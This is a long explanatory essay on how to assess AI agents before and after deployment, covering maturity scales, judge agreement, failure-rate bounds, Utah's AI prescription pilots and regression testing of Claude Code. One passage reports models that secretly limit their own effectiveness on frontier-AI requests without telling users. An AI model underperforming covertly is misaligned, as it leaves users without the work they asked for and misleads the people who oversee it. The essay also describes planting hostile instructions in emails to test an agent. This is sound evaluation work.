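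The individual ratings stayed consistent even when the levels did not. When both panels rated a capability, they gave the same rating 84% of the time, even though the dossiers had changed. In 116 of the 871 possible comparisons, though, only one panel could give a rating. The usual agreement statistics leave out these cases, but a single missing rating at a gate can change the level. A published agreement figure for ratings could therefore make a scale's levels look much more repeatable than they are.

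Even the 27 matches out of 30 may overstate the method's reliability. All the judges came from one model family and had the same instructions, so they may have agreed because they made the same mistakes. No person rated the agents for comparison. A program confirmed that 99% of the judges' quotations were in the files, but nobody checked whether the quoted text supported the ratings.

The judges also disagreed most about two of the safety capabilities. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.37 for separating untrusted text and 0.22 for reporting failures. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. An office assistant that reads strangers' mail depends on both capabilities, so its owners shouldn't rely heavily on one panel's view of either.

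A better dossier would solve part of the problem. Naik and colleagues suggest including the files that determine each gate, or letting the judges ask for more. The office assistant's engineers could easily supply these files because they know where their permissions code is. But they are also the most likely to be optimistic about that code, so an outsider should do the rating.

Naik and colleagues recommend the scale for deciding what to improve and for an initial look at which safeguards an agent has. They do not intend it for justifying deployment, certifying an agent or predicting incidents, and say that "no validity evidence supports these uses".

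### Levels for one task

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, is working on a scale that grades agents on what they do, regardless of how they are built. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that gives a finished product a separate level for each task.

| Level | What the product has to show for this task |
|---|---|
| R0 | Research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task |
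| R1 | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2 | It stays within the task |
| R3 | It protects confidential data, stays under the user's control, and copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4 | It resists attacks and misuse |
| R5 | It is predictable, explains its actions, and meets the remaining requirements |

Good tests are expensive to build and there are thousands of tasks, so MLCommons plans to build the test for each level only when products seem ready for it. It takes failure on a research benchmark as a sign that a product probably can't do the task, but gives less weight to a pass, because the product may have exploited some quirk of the benchmark.

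This design suits a proven model in new scaffolding, because the model's reputation doesn't count. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with invented products that share one underlying model. Only the product whose developers did the full engineering work can manage a small shop's stock. Another product, trained further on a public benchmark for that job, does well on the benchmark but not in a more realistic test.

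By December 2025, no agent had gone beyond R0 on any of the prototype's four tasks: booking flights, managing retail orders, supporting mobile phone users and running a vending machine business. On the first three, the best agents were too unreliable over four attempts in a row to justify building an R1 test. On the vending machine task they might have been good enough, but McGregor and colleagues wanted to look more closely. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

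A program can score a benchmark the same way every time, which removes one source of disagreement. People still have to decide which tasks to include and what score is high enough, and McGregor and colleagues base the move from R0 to R1 partly on judgement. Resistance to attack comes late in the order of levels because agents that fail the earlier tests are rarely secure. But anyone can send the office assistant an email, so it would need R4 before it handled any real mail.

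### Fifteen opinions about readiness

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes a combined score called CLEAR, which stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Latency is how long the agent takes, efficacy is how often it succeeds, and assurance covers security and compliance with company policy. Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments then each reviewed the results of 40 tasks and rated the agents' readiness on a five-point scale. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the CLEAR score and 0.41 with efficacy alone.

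A correlation from so small a sample is very uncertain. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to transform the correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ data points. It isn't clear what Mehta counted as a data point, so the table gives approximate 95% intervals for two possibilities.

| | Correlation | If the 15 raters are the data points | If the six agents are the data points |
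|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.98 |
| Efficacy alone | 0.41 | −0.13 to 0.76 | −0.60 to 0.92 |

Fifteen data points are too few to tell whether efficacy alone is a fairly good guide to the ratings or no guide at all. Mehta reports a p-value of 0.03 for the correlation of 0.41, but with 15 data points it would be about 0.13, which is not statistically significant. The small number of agents is a more serious limit. A buyer wants to know whether the score would work for a seventh agent, and asking more people about the same six would hardly help.

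The ratings are also opinions about readiness, and the correlation does not involve how any agent performed after deployment. It therefore does not test Mehta's claim that CLEAR predicts "production success". The raters said they valued reliability most, followed by policy compliance and cost, all of which are in the CLEAR score. If they could see those figures when they rated the agents, the correlation may be high largely because the score and the raters used the same criteria. The raters agreed with one another fairly well (an alpha of 0.78), but people in the same job can share a mistaken view.

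Like the SRL, CLEAR lets a strength make up for a weakness. By default, each of its five parts counts for a fifth of the overall score, and cost is scored from 0 for the most expensive agent in the comparison to 1 for the cheapest. Cost alone therefore puts the cheapest of the six agents 0.2 ahead of the most expensive. Policy adherence ranged only from 0.82 to 0.93, so if it stands for assurance, it puts the most compliant agent only about 0.02 ahead of the least compliant. A company that notices this problem can change the weights.

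### Agreement is not validity

Assessors can give an agent the same maturity level without that level being valid. For a buyer, levels are valid if agents with higher levels fail less often or less badly. If assessors graded each agent by the length of its manual, for example, they would agree almost perfectly but learn very little about what the agents will do.

Assessors can also agree because a scale puts every deployment in the same band. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) scored 35 public deployments on a maturity scale that gives most weight to an organisation's weakest area, and all 35 landed in the lowest band. That may be a fair assessment of the industry. But if a second team also put all 35 in the lowest band, the two teams would agree on every deployment, and a buyer still couldn't use the bands to choose between the deployments.

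Disagreement, on the other hand, does limit validity. In the standard theory of measurement, random error weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{level}}\,R_{\text{failures}}}$$

The two $R$ terms are the reliabilities of the levels and the failure rates, each from 0 to 1. Suppose testers could measure failure rates perfectly, and kappa roughly approximates the reliability of the levels. Even if an agent's true maturity completely determined its failures, the observed correlation could be at most 0.89 with a kappa of 0.79, and at most 0.3 with a kappa of 0.09. Anyone who wants to test whether levels predict failures should therefore first decide what evidence the assessors will see.

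Nobody appears to have run such a test for agents. Naik and colleagues made 600 searches and collected 1,659 records, most of them about agents, but found only two other scales that grade an agent itself: the MLCommons prototype and the Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source tool with no published validation. None of the agent maturity and readiness models they examined reports how well its assessors agree on levels. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed something. Telukunta and colleagues mention a model whose higher levels go with fewer incidents, but that result comes from a simulation, and the model grades organisations, not agents.

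Naik and colleagues write that, until they complete a validation study of their scale, "any statement that more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported". They propose that testers who do not know the agents' levels cause tool and network faults in agents that do comparable work, and attack them with permission. They would look for a correlation of at least 0.3 between a higher score and a lower failure rate. They also expect agents that the safety gate holds back to commit violations at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than agents with similar scores that pass it.

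By the usual calculation, such a study would need about 85 agents to detect a correlation of 0.3 four times out of five, far more than anyone has graded so far. Counting real incidents instead would take less work, but the results would be harder to interpret. Popular agents attract more reports, and companies may give the most dangerous work to the agents they consider best built, which could make good engineering look harmful.

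There are still reasons to expect some connection. Several of the gates correspond to failures that have already happened, and an agent that must ask before deleting mail will very probably delete less by mistake. But that supports the approval step whether or not the overall level predicts anything. The office assistant's engineers would get more from the individual safety ratings than from the level, because they can turn each rating into a test.

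Assessors could also do without a general level. The method in *READY or Not* (2026) qualifies an agent for a specific workflow. It measures the combined reliability and cost of the agent and the people who oversee it, then confirms the result on held-out cases. Two agents that perform almost equally well on their own can need quite different amounts of supervision to reach the same reliability.

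## How can the evidence be turned into a decision to deploy?

After collecting test results, safety ratings and a list of known faults, the office assistant's company still has to decide how good the results must be before it switches the assistant on, and what the assistant may do if they are only fairly good. The company could set requirements in advance and reject any agent that misses one. It could write an argument that the agent is safe enough for a particular use and ask an outsider to look for flaws in it. Or it could release the agent gradually, with people checking all of its work at first and less of it later.

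### Fixed gates

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose basing the requirements for deployment on how much damage an agent could do. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how far harm could spread and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its average. In their example, a tool that supports clinical or financial decisions averages only 1.42 but goes into the highest tier because it reads regulated data. Agents in that tier need controls such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring, and may need approval from the company's board.

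Long-term memory also scores 3, so the office assistant would enter the highest tier once it could remember from week to week that an employee dislikes meetings before ten, even if it only suggested times. Liu and colleagues answer the objection that their rule is too restrictive by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is convincing for an agent that can make payments, but much less so for one that remembers when people like to meet.

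A gate also depends on accurate scores. In the same paper's illustration, agents that carry out purchases and payments score 1 for their authority to act. Under the rubric, a 1 is for agents that only read or advise, and a 3 is for agents with full authority to execute transactions. Scoring these agents 3 would move them from the medium tier to the highest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently.

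Other gates depend on performance. Utah has a programme that temporarily waives some rules so that companies can test AI services. One participant, Legion, uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before they reach a pharmacy and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must then exceed 99%. The AI must also hand a patient over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

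Numbers like these are easy to check and hard for a manager with a deadline to dismiss. But an agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, so someone still has to read the disagreements.

### A written safety argument

A written safety argument, which engineers often call a safety case, starts with a claim about one use, then gives the evidence for it and the doubts that remain. For the office assistant, the claim might be that it never reveals an employee's preferences to anyone else. The evidence might be several hundred lookups by employees who share a surname. A remaining doubt might be what happens when a manager gives a secretary access to the manager's account.

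An assumption is harder to overlook once it is written down. Anyone writing an argument for Ariane 5 would have had to state that the horizontal velocity value would stay small enough for the software to convert, and a reviewer who had the new trajectory could have refuted that.

The main cost of making an argument for deployment is skilled labour. The writers may be as optimistic as engineers who rate their own technology, and a long document can make thin evidence look thorough. The argument is therefore worth little unless an independent reader can see the test records. It also doesn't give buyers a number for comparing two products.

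Utah requires something close to a written argument from a company that wants an exemption. The company must submit a detailed deployment and safety plan, which officials review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with another participant, Nolla Health, limits the company to what its plan describes and requires the written consent of all parties for any change. The agreement also states that it does not endorse the technology.

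A plan that satisfies its reviewers can still fail to convince others. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend a pilot by Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It argued that each refill is a chance to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

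Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI must ask about side effects and effectiveness, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Patients must also see a physician at regular intervals.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A high agreement rate is good evidence that the AI renews the same prescriptions a physician would. It is much weaker evidence that patients are as well looked after as before, because a physician checking one renewal may not notice that the patient has needed an examination since spring. A written argument can't settle such a dispute, but it can help people see which claim they disagree about.

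### Gradual release

Utah's officials rely most on gradual release. They argue that physicians catch the AI's mistakes while the state gathers data, and that the state can change or cancel a pilot if safety falls short. Gradual release also exposes an agent to situations its testers didn't think of. Summer Yue's trouble, for example, began only when her agent reached her real inbox.

The first users bear some of the risk, and checking the agent's work takes almost as much effort as doing it. Reviewers may also grow careless after a hundred correct answers in a row, around the time the agent's record starts to look good enough to relax the checks.

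The record may also cover only the easier cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures Doctronic reported to the state. Between January and September, the company received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic says publicly that its results show 97% agreement with doctors. Passing difficult requests to a person is sensible, but if the 97% covers only the requests the AI completed, it doesn't show how well the AI would handle the other three-quarters. If the company later lets the AI complete most requests, it would need new evidence for the ones it used to pass on.

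### What companies do now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main results concern the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Practice | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 respondents |
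| It takes fewer than 5 | 47% | 60 respondents |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 respondents |
| Another model judges the output | 52% | 31 respondents |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 31 respondents |
| The agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance | 80% | 20 teams |
| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 teams |

The figure for human checking comes from about 23 of 31 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 86%. It is fairly safe to say that most of these teams rely on people for checking, but the sample is too small to establish that three-quarters do.

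Most of these companies seem to release agents gradually, with few formal tests. They often release an agent to their own staff first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is nearby. They also limit what a mistake can do. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for an engineer. Other teams let an agent make changes in a sandbox and check the result against rules before it goes any further. Another gives the agent the same access rights as the person using it.

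Some teams have a second model score its confidence in each answer. Experts review the answers with low scores, plus a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, nobody would find the wrong answers that received high scores.

People can also check an agent's work too early to tell whether it was good. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval learns of some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues found that teams currently prioritize quality over security, although 69% of the agents in their survey retrieve confidential data.

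These practices are common among agents that reached users, but the study has no comparison group of agents that failed, so it can't show that the practices are why these agents succeeded. The researchers recruited many respondents through their professional networks. The data date from April to November 2025. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, and companies may now allow more than ten steps.

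### What a run of successes shows

Whichever approach a company takes, it has to know how much a good test result proves. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently each time. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record of this length would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

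The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column applies the bound to an office that makes 500 requests a week.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every two weeks |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound. Even if an agent never fails, 300 runs can't establish a bound below 1%, so a company that needs 0.1% has to find 3,000 cases or protect itself in some other way.

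One failure raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, so the company would need about 474 runs to support "below 1%". Legion's AI could disagree with physicians on 9 of 1,000 requests and still pass the 99% gate, but the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be about 1.6%.

Strict gates also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 500 runs is five times better than a 1% requirement, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure ($0.998^{300}$). A team that gets a bad result will be tempted to make a small change and run the test again. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, so if the team makes ten attempts with changes that make no real difference, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The company should therefore record every attempt and use new cases each time.

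The runs must also be independent and representative. Thirty requests repeated ten times each are not 300 independent runs, because an agent that can handle a request once can probably do so again. If all 300 requests come from the engineers who built the assistant, the bound applies only to the kinds of requests that engineers think of.

Repeating requests does help measure how consistently an agent succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row ($0.9^8$). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. An employee who gives the assistant eight jobs a week would call an agent with a 90% success rate unreliable, though its benchmark score might look respectable.

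A retry may fix a random failure if something detects it. Retrying won't help if the agent always fails on the same requests, so the company has to identify those requests and keep them away from the agent.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health's pilot began in autumn 2026. An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the AI can then issue a first prescription for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

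Other accounts differ in the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on a company blog post, reports that two physicians will independently approve each early prescription, and that a 10% sample will be reviewed every month in the last stage. It also says physicians will review every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a person. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

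If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the AI's error rate is about 3%. After 500 error-free cases it is about 0.6%, which would still allow 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients.

The 95% agreement requirement is much looser. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%. Assuming each patient counts as one case, an AI that disagreed with physicians 8% of the time would have an 18% chance of meeting the requirement.

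How errors are defined matters as much as the number of cases. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, so if no patients are harmed, that is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The prescriptions that physicians reject or change are better evidence about the AI alone. Even when the physician agrees with the AI, both may be wrong, for example if they approve a cream without knowing the patient is allergic to it because the patient forgot to say so. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also lean towards it. Nolla could test for this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's.

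Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none among the first 500. The 10% sample in the final stage would also miss most individual mistakes. If the AI made ten in a month, the sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time, although physicians would also see any that caused a reported side effect.

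These limits would be alarming for heart medicine, but they are easier to accept here because the AI can prescribe only skin treatments from a preapproved list and the pilot excludes severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A wrong choice will usually mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. 500 good results with creams would not be enough to justify adding oral medicines, because the worst outcome would be different. Good results would not settle every legal question either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

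### One assessment of the office assistant

All the results in this example are invented. The company first states what the assistant will do, which is arrange meetings for a few hundred employees, who together make about 500 requests a week. The company's engineers then list the system's parts and connections, and mark any that are new or used in a new way.

| Part or connection | New? | Best evidence so far | Next step |
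|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Newly used with tools and mail | Long public use in chat | Continue |
| Memory store | New | Works when run alone | Continue |
| Orchestration | New | Works when run alone | Continue |
| Calendar service | Newly used by a program | Years of use by staff | Continue |
| Memory store to model | New | Returns preferences for one test user | Stop and test |
| Incoming mail to model | New | Tidy messages only | Stop and test |
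| Permissions to every tool that sends or deletes | New | An engineer read the code | Stop and test |
| Employee's "stop" command to orchestration | New | None | Stop and test |

NASA's lowest-level rule would reduce this table to a single rating of 3, which wouldn't show the engineers which rows to work on. They treat a connection as critical if its failure could do harm before anyone noticed, and they test all four critical connections before continuing.

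A test of the whole assistant can't replace these separate tests. If 2% of requests come from employees who share a surname with a colleague, 300 requests will include about six such cases. Six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. (This uses the full formula because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few runs.) So the engineers run 300 lookups for employees with shared surnames, and find that the memory store sometimes returns the wrong person's preference. They make it search by staff number and repeat the test with new cases. They also plant instructions in emails, try every route for sending or deleting, and tell the assistant to stop while it is working on a task.

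Next they freeze the configuration and run it on a duplicate mailbox and calendar. The 300 requests come from staff in different departments, and none of the requests was used in development. In each run the assistant suggests a time, reserves it in the employee's calendar and prepares an invitation. Before the test, the company writes down the highest failure rate at which it would let the assistant take each action without approval.

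| Action | Highest acceptable failure rate | Result and 95% upper bound | Main remaining doubt | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a time | 10% | 12 failures in 300 (6%) | Few requests involved other time zones | Allowed |
| Reserve a time in the employee's own calendar | 1% | No failures in 300 (1%) | Few meetings were recurring | Allowed, with an undo button |
| Invite a colleague | 0.1% | 1 failure in 300 (1.6%) | Employees may approve without reading | Employee approves each one |
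| Email someone outside the company | 0.1% | 2 blocked attempts with 100 hostile emails | Nobody knows how common such emails are | Drafts only |
| Delete mail | 0.01% | Not tested | Everything | No access |

The limits in the second column are gates, and each row gives a short safety argument, its evidence and the main doubt about it. Invitations would have needed approval whatever the test showed, because 300 runs are too few to support a limit of 0.1%. For outside mail, the company counts the two blocked attempts as failures.

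Approval stops only the errors that employees notice, and the company can also measure how often they notice them. In a practice session it mixes 60 wrong invitations in with correct ones, and employees catch 45 of them, or 75%. If the assistant gets one invitation in 300 wrong and employees miss a quarter of those, about one in 1,200 will go out wrong, which meets the 0.1% limit. If the assistant's error rate were at the upper bound of 1.6%, however, 0.4% would go out wrong, which exceeds the limit. The company might reasonably start with twenty volunteers and make the approval screen show the name, date and time in large type.

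If the trial goes well, the company can extend the assistant to the whole office. It can later consider letting the assistant invite colleagues without approval, if employees have caught no mistakes in a long series of invitations. Because employees catch only three-quarters of mistakes, the upper bound on the mistake rate is $3/(0.75n)$. The company therefore needs 4,000 invitations to support a bound of 0.1%, rather than the 3,000 it would need if employees caught every mistake. If every request leads to one invitation, the office will take eight weeks to reach 4,000. The count is valid only if the configuration stays the same throughout.

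## When does an assessment stop being valid?

If the office assistant's engineers edit its prompt every Friday, the count of invitations restarts each Monday and never passes 500. The assistant needs 4,000 before it can invite colleagues without approval. However many invitations it had sent over the year, a week without errors would support an upper bound of 0.8% on its error rate, which is eight times the company's limit.

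Commercial agents can change even faster. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 versions between 20 April and 18 September 2026, nearly one a day. Many probably fix small bugs, but a routine update can also change what the model reads. The 18 September version began taking project instructions from AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md file. If a team had written an AGENTS.md for another product, this update could have changed their agent's instructions without the team changing anything.

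### How long a rating lasts

GAO doesn't set a standard period for which a readiness assessment stays valid. The experts it consulted said a rating is useful for one to six months, depending on the type of technology and how fast it evolves. That range is opinion rather than measurement, and it comes from people who mostly work on government programmes that take years. At its recent pace, Claude Code would go through more than 150 versions in six months.

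Naik and colleagues have an AgentStripes level expire mainly when the system changes. A result applies to one commit (a saved state of the code) and lapses with a new release. Ratings based on the agent's runs also lapse when the model endpoint (the service through which the scaffolding calls the model) changes, even if the code stays the same. Anyone who wants to reuse a result more than twelve months old must first repeat the assessment.

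Under these rules, a level for Claude Code would last little more than a day. That is reasonable for a published rating, because a buyer usually can't tell which updates are harmless. A company that knows exactly what it changed can keep more of its evidence. GAO also allows for this. It doesn't require every assessment to cover every critical technology, and officials can sometimes check a programme's existing evidence instead of ordering a new assessment.

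The twelve-month limit accounts for changes outside the agent. For example, the office might open a branch in another time zone, or attackers might find new ways to hide instructions in email. The old tests would then no longer represent the assistant's work, even though the assistant had not changed.

### What each change undoes

A test result survives a change if nothing it depended on is different. The table applies this to the office assistant.

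| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything that involves the model, including ordinary requests, safety tasks and hostile mail | Tests of the scaffolding alone, such as memory lookups and blocked sends |
| New tool | Every route for sending, sharing or deleting, plus a sample of old requests | Tests of the other tools in isolation |
| Altered prompt | A broad set of complete requests, on each model in use | Memory lookups and permissions enforced in code |
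| Changed memory handling | Long, idle and resumed sessions, and lookups for employees who share a surname | Permissions enforced in code, and short requests that use no stored facts |
| Wider permissions | The newly allowed actions, especially with hostile mail | Counts of what the assistant attempted before |
| Silent change by a supplier | The same as for a new model, once someone notices | The same as for a new model |

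A new tool affects requests that don't need it, because its description goes into the prompt and the model may choose it by mistake. So the engineers should also rerun some old requests.

A new model may also need a new prompt. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model. The prompt for the newest models is 80% shorter, partly because examples that helped older models constrained newer ones. So a prompt that passed its tests with the old model needs testing again with the new one. If the office assistant gets worse after its model and prompt have both changed, its engineers can run the new model with the old prompt to help find out which change is responsible.

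Wu also said that the team runs all its tests on each new model to make sure it is strictly better than the old one before swapping it in. A higher total score would not be enough for the office assistant, because the total can rise even when the new model fails some tasks that the old one passed. When Liu and Han switched models, 26% of task outcomes changed. The engineers should read every case that the old model handled and the new one didn't.

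Prompt changes can break parts of the scaffolding that nobody edited. Shihipar said that a prohibition in the system prompt may conflict with a user's later request or with a skill, which confuses the model. For example, if engineers prohibit long messages, they should rerun a skill that formats meeting notes.

Wider permissions are different because they can make the assistant more dangerous without changing its behaviour. In testing, it tried twice to email outsiders and was blocked. If the company let it email outsiders freely, the same behaviour would send two emails to strangers. The old count is still useful, but it is now a reason not to widen the permissions.

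Silent changes are the hardest to handle. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025, a faulty upgrade to the software that runs its models made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Some requests got less intelligent answers, malformed responses or errors in tool use. A company that had pinned its model version would still have been affected. The fault lasted through two full working days, in which the office would make about 200 requests.

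A supplier can also limit a model only on certain subjects. Willison reports that in 2026 people objected to a policy in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable and Mythos. The models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit their own effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic then agreed to make the limit visible for Fable 5. Tests about meetings would never have revealed it, and a company building a research agent might have blamed its own scaffolding.

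### Why small declines escape notice

Suppose a change lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 57%. Someone who gives it eight tasks a week will see about one extra failure a month. An operator who watches 500 tasks a week can expect 15 more failures a week, but chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of about 11. In automated work, larger declines can also go unnoticed for a while. A user quoted by InfoQ said drops in quality are obvious in interactive use but silent in automated pipelines "until 3 tasks downstream".

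A test can detect the fall, but it takes many runs. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, the number of independent runs needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.485}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. Because the difference is squared, small falls take many more runs to detect. A fall from 60% to 50% would take only about 385 runs per version.

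Running both versions on the same tasks takes fewer runs, because it removes the luck of one version getting easier tasks. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't help to show which is better, so only the share of tasks with different outcomes, $d$, matters:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Share of tasks with different outcomes | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
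| 5% | 440 |
| 13%, as when Liu and Han switched scaffolds | 1,130 |
| 26%, as when they switched models | 2,260 |
| 49%, if the two versions' results were unrelated | 4,200 |

If outcomes differ on 13% of 1,130 tasks, about 147 tasks are affected. Roughly 90 would change from success to failure, and 57 from failure to success. The comparison takes 2,260 runs, instead of about 8,400 with separate tasks. Liu and Han's percentages come from 45 hard coding tasks, so the share of tasks with different outcomes could be lower for routine office requests.

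Most teams have far fewer tasks than this. With 400 shared tasks and the same 13% share, a test would detect the 3-point fall only about 40% of the time, so more often than not the team would find no regression even though the change had done harm. Readers can't tell how much a finding of "no regression" means unless the team also reports how small a fall its test could have detected.

Small declines can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers performance by one point, every version may look as good as the one before it, although the last is ten points worse than the first. The office assistant's engineers should keep one old configuration and compare every new version with it as well as with the previous version. They can do this only while the supplier still offers the old model.

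Frequent testing produces false alarms. If Anthropic had tested each of those 130 or so versions at the 5% level, it could have expected six or seven even if nothing had changed, about half of them apparent declines. Outside monitoring has the same problem. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown logged how often each agent solved SWE-bench Pro tasks and gave each day's figure a 90% interval. Over 95 days, nine or ten of an agent's intervals would be expected to miss its true rate by chance. One bad day is therefore weak evidence that an agent has got worse, but a run of bad weeks is much stronger evidence.

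### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic announced several new precautions in April 2026 after tracing the decline in Claude Code to three changes in its scaffolding. The table lists them alongside the faults they might have caught.

| Precaution | Fault it might have caught | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version | The bug that discarded reasoning | Another change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even in public versions |
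| A broad set of tests for every prompt change, on each model | The instruction to write less | Tests find only the kinds of harm they cover |
| Removing prompt lines one at a time | The instruction to write less | Lines can do harm in combination |
| Waiting periods, more tests and gradual rollout for changes that might lower intelligence | The lower reasoning effort | Someone has to recognise the risk in advance |
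| Automated code review that can see more of the code | The bug that discarded reasoning | Anthropic reports a trial on this one known bug |

The most serious doubt is about waiting periods. Anthropic saw the change that introduced the bug as an efficiency improvement, so the engineers might not have counted it as one that could lower intelligence. A rule covering every change to how the agent handles its record would have been harder to avoid.

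The code review trial was encouraging but very small. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. However, a reviewer that flags every change would also have found it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms there were.

Willison's July 2026 interview provides some evidence of follow-through. The person responsible for Claude Code's system prompt must approve any change to it. The team combines outside tests with a larger internal set, and is adding tests of behaviour that users complain about, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for its automated reviewer. Wu said that even with these methods, the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt is an improvement.

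This shows that Anthropic has put at least some of its plans into practice, but not that fewer harmful changes now reach users. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how many got through before and after April, and it doesn't appear to have done so. Even those numbers would be hard to compare, because the models have also changed and better testing finds faults that would once have gone unreported. The pace of releases has hardly slowed. The changelog lists ten versions in the ten days up to the last fix on 20 April, and nearly one a day since then. Anthropic could keep up that pace with waiting periods for risky changes if most changes skip them.

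### When the scaffolding changes every week

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Claude Code* lists costs of $66 to $332, depending on the model, for a run of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, or about $1.50 to $7.40 per task. At those prices, the 2,260 runs needed to detect a 3-point fall would cost roughly $3,300 to $16,700, or $170,000 to $870,000 a year if repeated weekly. Moving a meeting costs much less than reproducing a scientific paper, as CORE-Bench tasks require, but these figures exclude the cost of paying people to write the tasks and examine the failures.

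Some of GAO's experts feared that managers would stop doing frequent assessments if each one had to meet the full standard. GAO therefore recommends smaller self-assessments between major decisions. A team whose scaffolding changes weekly needs a similar compromise. It can update less often, rely more on automatic tests, or give the agent less power.

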